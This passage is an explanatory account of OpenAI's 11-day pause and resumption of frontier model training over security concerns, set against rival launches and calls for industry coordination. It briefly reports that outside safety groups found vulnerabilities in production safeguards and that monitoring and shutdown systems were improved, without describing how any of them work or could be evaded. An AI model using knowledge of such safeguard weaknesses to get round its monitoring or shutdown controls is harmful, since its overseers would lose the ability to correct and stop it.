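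OpenAI resumed training and internal use of the models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published what the pause cost. It lost 11 days of training on some of the most expensive computers in the world, and by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra it gave up or postponed whatever the model would have earned. But nobody outside the company had built anything on GPT-6.1 Astra, so OpenAI didn't have to supply a substitute or compensate anyone. By contrast, protests from the many people attached to GPT-4o delayed that model's withdrawal by six months.

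Anthropic, Google and Meta do not appear to have stopped training because OpenAI did. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's pause, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, the day before the pause ended. Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the industry to coordinate the pace of progress, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had agreed. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, though Meta had delayed one of its models over safety concerns.

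OpenAI could pause only its own training, so each extra week gave competitors time to catch up or move further ahead. This doesn't prove that competition cut the pause short. OpenAI says it resumed because it had found and fixed the weaknesses and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. Outsiders can't yet fully check that. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had found several new vulnerabilities in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched those that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

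By late October OpenAI was training its most advanced models again, this time without internet access. The reports on the restart give no new release date for GPT-6.1 Astra.
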